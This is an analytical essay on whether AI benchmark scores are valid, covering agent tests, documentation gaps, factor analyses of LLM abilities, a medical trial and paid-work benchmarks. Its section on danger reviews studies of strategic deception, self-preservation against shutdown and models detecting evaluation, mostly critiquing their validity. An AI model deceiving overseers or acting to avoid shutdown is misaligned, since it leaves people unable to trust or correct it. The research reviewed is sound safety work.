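The strongest claim is that the model can reason scientifically. This is a claim about a construct, so the evaluator has to show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of scientific reasoning, such as expert assessments, and don't just reflect memory for facts. The evaluator could separate reasoning from memory by changing a condition in each question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, much of the original score probably came from recall. The evaluator also needs a nomological network that relates scientific reasoning to other abilities, but few such networks exist for AI systems.

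It isn't always obvious which claims are demanding. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk about this framework, mentions a user who sees a high GPQA score and wonders whether Claude can help with high-school homework. Helping a 15-year-old requires explaining things at the right level, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure, even though school science is easier than the science in GPQA.

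Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The same score might therefore justify using a model for puzzle games but not for medical triage.

### Claims about danger

Tests of harmful behavior raise the same questions, and the answers can have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

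Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, used the framework to review 19 studies. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. The studies tested for eight properties that might contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. Three raters judged each study separately for every property it covered, which made 25 assessments:

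| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct (does the test measure the property?) | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content (does it cover the whole property?) | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External (would the result hold in real use?) | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Tests of situational awareness show why construct validity is difficult to establish. Some studies test whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated, but if the evaluation uses a public benchmark, the model may only be recognizing text from its training data. Contamination in a mathematics test inflates the score for an ability the model may have to some extent anyway, whereas here researchers can mistake recognition of familiar text for situational awareness itself. Scores on another test of situational awareness correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, so that test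 may partly measure general ability.

One study of self-preservation gave the model no harmless way to reach its goal, so a harmful choice might reflect a drive to avoid shutdown or only an attempt to solve the problem as given. Most of the deception studies prompted or strongly guided the model to deceive, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted.

None of this is evidence that the systems are safe. An artificial scenario can exaggerate a danger or miss it. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

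The ratings don't distinguish much between better and worse studies, because 24 of 25 assessments fall in the same category. The raters also had access to the same AI-written lists of possible weaknesses, so their votes were less independent than three separate readings would be. And the studies cover models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

### Tests for agents

Agents that use software tools are harder to test than models that only answer questions. An evaluator needs a task, a way to decide whether the agent succeeded, and often a simulated customer or colleague for the agent to deal with. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence of problems with all three.

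In a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that Caban cites, seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed ways of judging the outcome. On one set of airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. This can happen when, for example, the correct result is to leave a booking unchanged. A real agent that scores 50% on that set may have passed the same 38 tasks out of 100 by doing nothing and completed only 12 of the remaining 62, which is 19%. Running a do-nothing agent first takes very little effort and shows what score is possible without doing anything.

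Simulated users are another source of error in benchmarks. In a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, agents' success rates on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for those of Standard American English.

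For the judging stage, Caban surveyed 55 papers and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. Omitting such a measure is also not always a fault. If a program checks whether the right seat is booked, there are no raters to compare, although the program may still be checking the wrong thing.

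Caban suggests multiplying the validity of the three stages. If they retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the result retains 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a heuristic, and it can't be more than that, because nobody knows how to express validity as a percentage of a signal. He couldn't put a figure on the judging stage for any of the benchmarks he tried. The underlying idea is still sound, because perfect agreement among judges can't fix a task that an agent passes by doing nothing.

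### What people publish with a score

To judge whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after, a reader needs to know how the scores were produced. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that gathers published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and shows what information is missing. It reports whether a reader could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports are comparable.

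The system also identifies what a reported score refers to. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on MATH-500, one version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two suppliers could both quote a "MATH" score based on different sets of problems.

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% were reported with at least one basic setting missing that is needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both outside evaluators and developers had reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these details, while the developers supplied none.

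For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organizations had published scores on the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold is the same however many questions a benchmark has. But a company that compares two suppliers' self-reported scores could easily be comparing their test setups instead of their models.

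For the median benchmark, the system found only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for, such as the test's goals and known limitations. This figure probably makes practice look worse than it is, because much of that documentation comes from an automatically generated collection that covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark is almost certainly not among them. Even complete documentation wouldn't establish validity, because Reuel and colleagues record only whether an explanation of the construct exists, and readers have to judge whether it is any good.

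### Progress on imperfect tests

One can object that this is too strict, because imperfect benchmarks have accompanied much real progress. Even the critics accept much of that. Raji and colleagues say that today's deep learning would not have been possible without ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, and that BERT, a breakthrough language model, was first proven on GLUE. They add that before a US government program created a common set of face photographs in the 1990s, few developers of face recognition tested on the same images, so nobody could make an informed comparison. Salaudeen and colleagues add that methods which improve results on several benchmarks tend to do better on new, real-world tasks.

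This record is good evidence that benchmarks can show which of two methods is better, since an error that both share doesn't change their order. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, but it could still show which program learned more from pictures. The record is much weaker support for claims about what a score means, such as Microsoft's about DeBERTa. Benchmarks that led to progress are also easier to remember. Wagstaff observed that years of competition to classify irises and mushrooms seemed to have had no effect on botany or mycology.

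The early shared tests also gave every competitor the same training data and had a referee score the results, so a higher score usually meant a better method. LLM benchmarks have mostly lost this advantage because developers choose their own training data. A higher score may come from a better method, more data, or data that happened to include the test.

The objection helps the company with the complaints less than it would help a researcher comparing two methods on the same data, because the company is comparing finished models whose training data it can't inspect. The company can still use benchmarks to rule out hopeless models. If both models do well on new problems like those in GSM8K, either one can probably add up a disputed bill, but the company won't know which is more likely to leave out the refund request.

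## Do scores reveal general abilities and predict usefulness in practice?

A high score on GSM8K would be more useful to the company if it also indicated how well a model performs tasks that GSM8K doesn't test. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the correlations between benchmarks, and in what happens when people use the models in practice.

### Factors behind many scores

If LLMs that do well in mathematics also do well in law and reading, a few abilities may explain many scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) looked for such abilities by applying factor analysis to 29 LLMs' results on 27 tasks from HELM. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance, and named them comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

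The statistical model fitted poorly, as the researchers expected with so few LLMs. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other LLM scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The factor may therefore reflect little more than one developer's large lead on a particular group of tasks.

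*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample of 591 LLMs and 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but a statistical model with those four abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with one general factor, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, fitted acceptably. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in human test scores. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether this factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training.

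Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in forecasting. A scaling law is a formula that relates an LLM's performance to the resources that went into training it. Such formulas usually hold only within a family, a series of LLMs that one developer trained in much the same way, because some developers get more performance out of the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues reduced the benchmark scores of 77 LLMs to three principal components, which are weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. The first captured nearly 80%. Within each family, it followed a straight line:

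S = θ log C + ν

Here S is an LLM's score on the component, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and θ and ν are constants for its family. Because S is calculated from benchmark scores alone, we can use it to compare LLMs from different families even when their developers keep C secret. Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weaker LLMs to estimate how S relates to performance on harder tasks, and then accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks. They also published their formulas in advance and found that they predicted the performance of LLMs released later well.

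This is strong evidence that benchmark scores carry over to other benchmarks. It leaves open what the benchmarks have in common.

### Size or ability?

In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), one of the reviewers of the 445 benchmarks, argues that these methods wrongly treat an LLM's scale as an ability. Larger LLMs do better at almost everything. If extra size improves arithmetic and sarcasm detection for unrelated reasons, the two scores will still rise together across LLMs, and a factor analysis of the scores alone will show what looks like a general ability.

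Similarly, if researchers test children aged 6 to 16 in reading and mathematics, much of the correlation between the two sets of scores will come from age. The correlation will be weaker among children who are all ten.

An ordinary factor model describes the scores of one LLM, number j, as

bⱼ = L fⱼ + eⱼ

where bⱼ is the list of its benchmark scores and fⱼ is the shorter list of its abilities. L is a table of loadings, which give the effect of each ability on each score. The last term, eⱼ, contains whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark, such as a confusing answer format. Principal components have no such term, so those quirks end up in the estimates of ability.

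Kearns's "structured capabilities model" keeps the error term and adds an equation for where the abilities come from:

fⱼ = w log nⱼ + uⱼ

nⱼ is the LLM's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The list w has one coefficient per ability for how strongly that ability grows with size. uⱼ is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain, so two LLMs of the same size can still differ. (Kearns combines both equations as B′ = L[w log n] + E, and mentions the leftover part of each ability in the text.) If an ability's coefficient is 0.5, doubling an LLM's size raises the expected level of that ability by 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35.

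The B′ stands for transformed scores. Accuracy can't rise above 100% and rarely stays below the level of guessing, so it follows an S-shaped curve as LLMs grow. Kearns straightens the curve with

b′ = β + (1/α) × log[(b − c)/(1 − b)]

where b is the raw score on a task, c is the score expected from guessing, β is the task's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. With four answer options, c is 0.25. If α is 1, an improvement from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.54 to the transformed score, and an improvement from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.25.

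Kearns fitted several versions to the results of 4,395 LLMs on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on the public OpenLLM Leaderboard. The subtasks range from counting objects to spotting sarcasm. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Each version had five factors:

| Version | Variance explained by the largest factors | Share of the largest factor's variance that size predicts | Error of approximation (lower is better) |
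|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 72%, 16% | 47% | 0.088 |
| Transformed scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores with size (the structured model) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38% | 0.068 |

In the structured model, one factor mostly concerns simple counting and parsing, another concerns reasoning steps and common sense, and a third concerns keeping track of changes over many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor turns out to be an illusion once the language models' size is included, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac describe is best explained as a proxy for scale.

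The table doesn't support that explanation. The dominant factor also disappears in the second version, which has no information about size, so the transformation of the scores must have removed it. The factors that replace it correlate with one another, and correlated factors can share a general factor. Size predicts only about half of the variance in the original dominant factor.

A factor could correlate with model size and still be a real ability, just as reading is an ability even though it improves as children age. In Kearns's own equation, size raises abilities, so abilities should correlate with size.

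The case for the structured model rests on two other results. It does better on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since it uses each LLM's size and the other version doesn't. The version without size does slightly better on the measures of absolute fit.

Kearns also tested prediction by withholding each subtask in turn and estimating the LLMs' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the 80% of LLMs with the lowest scores on the withheld subtask to estimate how those abilities related to it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. So both methods captured something useful in the scores beyond the number of parameters.

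The structured model's lead over principal components is much less certain. It predicted better on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test doesn't seem to have paired the results by subtask, although both methods predicted the same ones. Pairing them gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the average gain comes from one subtask, on temporal sequences, where both methods did badly. The methods also differ in several ways at once. The structured model used transformed scores and information about size, while the principal components came from raw scores alone. The thesis clearly explains how to model size and ability separately, but it doesn't yet show that doing so gives better estimates of ability.

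*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much model size explains. The study tested 54 LLMs on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The first principal component correlated with the logarithm of size at 0.80, so size explained much of that component. But after the effect of size was removed from every task, two dimensions remained. These may reflect ability, but they may also reflect the amount and quality of training data, which parameter count doesn't capture.

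### A factor across models and an ability within one

Even a factor unrelated to size only describes differences between LLMs. Suppose three LLMs score 40, 60 and 80 in arithmetic, and the same in history. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation. The developer of the middle LLM then trains it on more arithmetic, and its arithmetic score rises to 75 while its history score stays at 60. If a single ability had produced both scores, history should have improved too. The factor correctly described how the three original LLMs differed, but it poorly predicted how training would change one of them.

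Burnell and colleagues found that LLMs with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modeling. Comparing one LLM before and after tuning would give stronger evidence that tuning caused the difference, because tuned and untuned LLMs may differ in other ways. Borsboom's requirement of a causal link between attribute and score also suggests this kind of experiment. Kearns makes no causal claim and suggests that future studies intervene on an LLM's internal circuits.

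Psychologists' names for abilities may not fit LLMs either. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups by origin, such as working memory and cognitive control, and checked whether an LLM's score on one task could be better predicted using scores on the others in its group. The improvement was small and unreliable. Of all 600,600 ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well. In simulations where tasks clustered about as strongly as they do in people, the test nearly always picked out the right groups, so the result wasn't simply due to a weak test. Repeating digits and spotting when a letter matches the one shown two or three steps earlier are both standard tests of working memory, but scores on the two correlate at 0.08 in LLMs, compared with 0.32 in people.

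A general factor can also coexist with large gaps in what a model can do. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found such a factor in the scores of 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten LLMs a task in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already ruled out. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got a text description, although the text added no information about where to look. A buyer who knew only GPT-5's position on the general factor would not have expected the format to matter so much.

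### Are related models separate cases?

Factor analysis usually assumes that cases are independent, which is roughly true of people in a survey but often not of LLMs. Of the 29 LLMs Burnell and colleagues analyzed, 21 came from three developers. Many LLMs on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few popular ones, and the 4,395 that Kearns analyzed share 64 architectures.

Related LLMs tend to give similar answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 LLMs. Of the 93 that had a relative in the sample, 56 gave answers most like a relative's, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Related LLMs can also share weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in several languages, chose items partly by whether a panel of LLMs failed them. Other LLMs from Meta and DeepSeek, which both had LLMs on the panel, did better on items chosen without using their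 relative's results. LLMs from OpenAI and Google showed no clear effect.

Suppose that 600 LLMs come from 20 families of 30, and that scores within a family correlate at 0.8. An average estimated from these LLMs is about as precise as one from 600/(1 + 29 × 0.8), or about 25, independent LLMs. A confidence interval that treats all 600 as independent would be about five times too narrow.

Ilić and Gignac anticipated this objection and discarded 85% of their original 3,862 LLMs, partly by comparing names. The results hardly changed under stricter or looser rules. But two LLMs can have very different names and the same ancestor, so this only partly answers the objection. Hou and colleagues use a better method, calculating uncertainty by resampling whole families and testing predictions on families not used to fit the statistical model. Kearns withheld subtasks but not families, so those prediction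 results don't show how well the estimated abilities would transfer to a new developer's LLMs.

### When people use the models

All these studies predict scores on one test from scores on others. The company wants to know what will happen when its staff rely on a summary, and a medical trial shows how much results in use can differ from test scores.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

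Working alone on the same cases, the LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the people without an LLM did.

The conversations suggest why. People often left out details that the LLM needed, and when it named the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. A medical exam question supplies all the relevant facts and asks for one answer, so it doesn't test whether people give the LLM the details it needs or use what it tells them. The LLMs' exam scores didn't predict how well people would do when using them, and conversations in which another LLM played the patient weren't a good guide either. In Kane's terms, the inference from test performance to performance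 in use failed, although the exam scores may have measured medical knowledge well.

The LLMs in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Finding out would take another trial, because exam scores have already proved misleading.

Many medical benchmarks consist of questions from licensing exams. In *Medical large language model benchmarks should prioritize construct validity*, Alaa and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can and should check these benchmarks against data from real clinical practice. When they did this in their first experiments, they found significant gaps between popular benchmarks and the tasks they represent. Licensing exams work for doctors partly because a doctor who passes has also spent years working with patients under supervision. An LLM can pass without that experience, so the same score supports a weaker conclusion.

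An accurate forecast doesn't show that acting on it will help. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) accept that software for detecting a diabetic eye disease in photographs measures what it should, because the disease is a defined condition with visible signs and the software agrees closely with eye specialists. They still want separate evidence before a clinic uses it to decide on referrals or treatment, since the result then also depends on factors such as image quality, missing clinical context and which patients come in.

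### What a randomized trial adds

A trial can test the effect of use directly. If chance decides who gets the AI system, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a large difference in results is hard to blame on anything else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles for such trials, four of them from an established framework for experiments. The company could apply them by randomly assigning its staff to summaries from model A or model B:

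- **Construct validity:** the outcome has to reflect what matters. If the company records only how quickly staff close complaints, a model that leaves out inconvenient details may win.
- **Internal validity:** the difference has to come from the models. Staff who swap summaries with colleagues, or a supplier who updates model A halfway through, would blur the comparison. The company can assign whole teams and fix the model versions.
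- **External validity:** a result from experienced staff in March may not hold for new staff, or for next year's models.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the data have to be sufficient for the claim.
- **Transparency:** other people should be able to see the prompts, versions and analysis plan, and repeat the calculation.

Collecting sufficient data can require thousands of cases. Suppose staff pay mistaken refunds on 4% of complaints with model A and 3% with model B. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company needs about 5,300 complaints per model at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The framework's recommended threshold for novel causal claims is 0.005, which raises the number to about 9,000. Assigning whole teams to each model raises it further, because complaints handled by one team aren't independent. A company that receives thousands of complaints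 a week could collect enough data, and it could reasonably use the 0.05 threshold to choose between two suppliers.

A trial might show that model B leads to fewer mistakes without showing why. Model B might report promises more accurately, or its cautious tone might make staff open the original complaint more often. The company would need to know which before asking the supplier for a more confident style. The separate counts of needed facts and false statements could help it find out.

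### Tests made from paid work

Trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. Tests built from real jobs are another way to get closer to practice. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the brief and any files the freelancer received. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work meets this standard.

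When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. With 240 projects, the standard error of the newer figure is about three percentage points, so chance can't account for the rise.

Judging practical usefulness from this test takes fewer inferences than judging it from an exam score, because each task was work that someone had paid for and the agent had to deliver all of it. An agent that designs a good floor plan but saves it in a file nobody can open fails the test, as it would fail a client. Multiple-choice questions about architecture would not detect this failure.

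The score still depends on which projects were sampled and who judges them. The projects come from freelance work that a person can do from a written brief, so the index leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. The medical trial suggests that this omission is serious, because people lost most of the benefit of the LLMs' knowledge in conversation with them. The judges also aren't the clients who paid for the work, and they may miss a structural mistake in an attractive drawing, much as crowdworkers missed factual errors in confident answers.

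The percentage also doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have misread the brief, lacked the skill, or been unable to operate the software, and each problem would need a different remedy. Two agents could both score 40% by completing different projects, one the animations and the other the spreadsheets. Someone who wants to use an agent for spreadsheets needs its results on those projects. If there are only ten, a success rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 69%.
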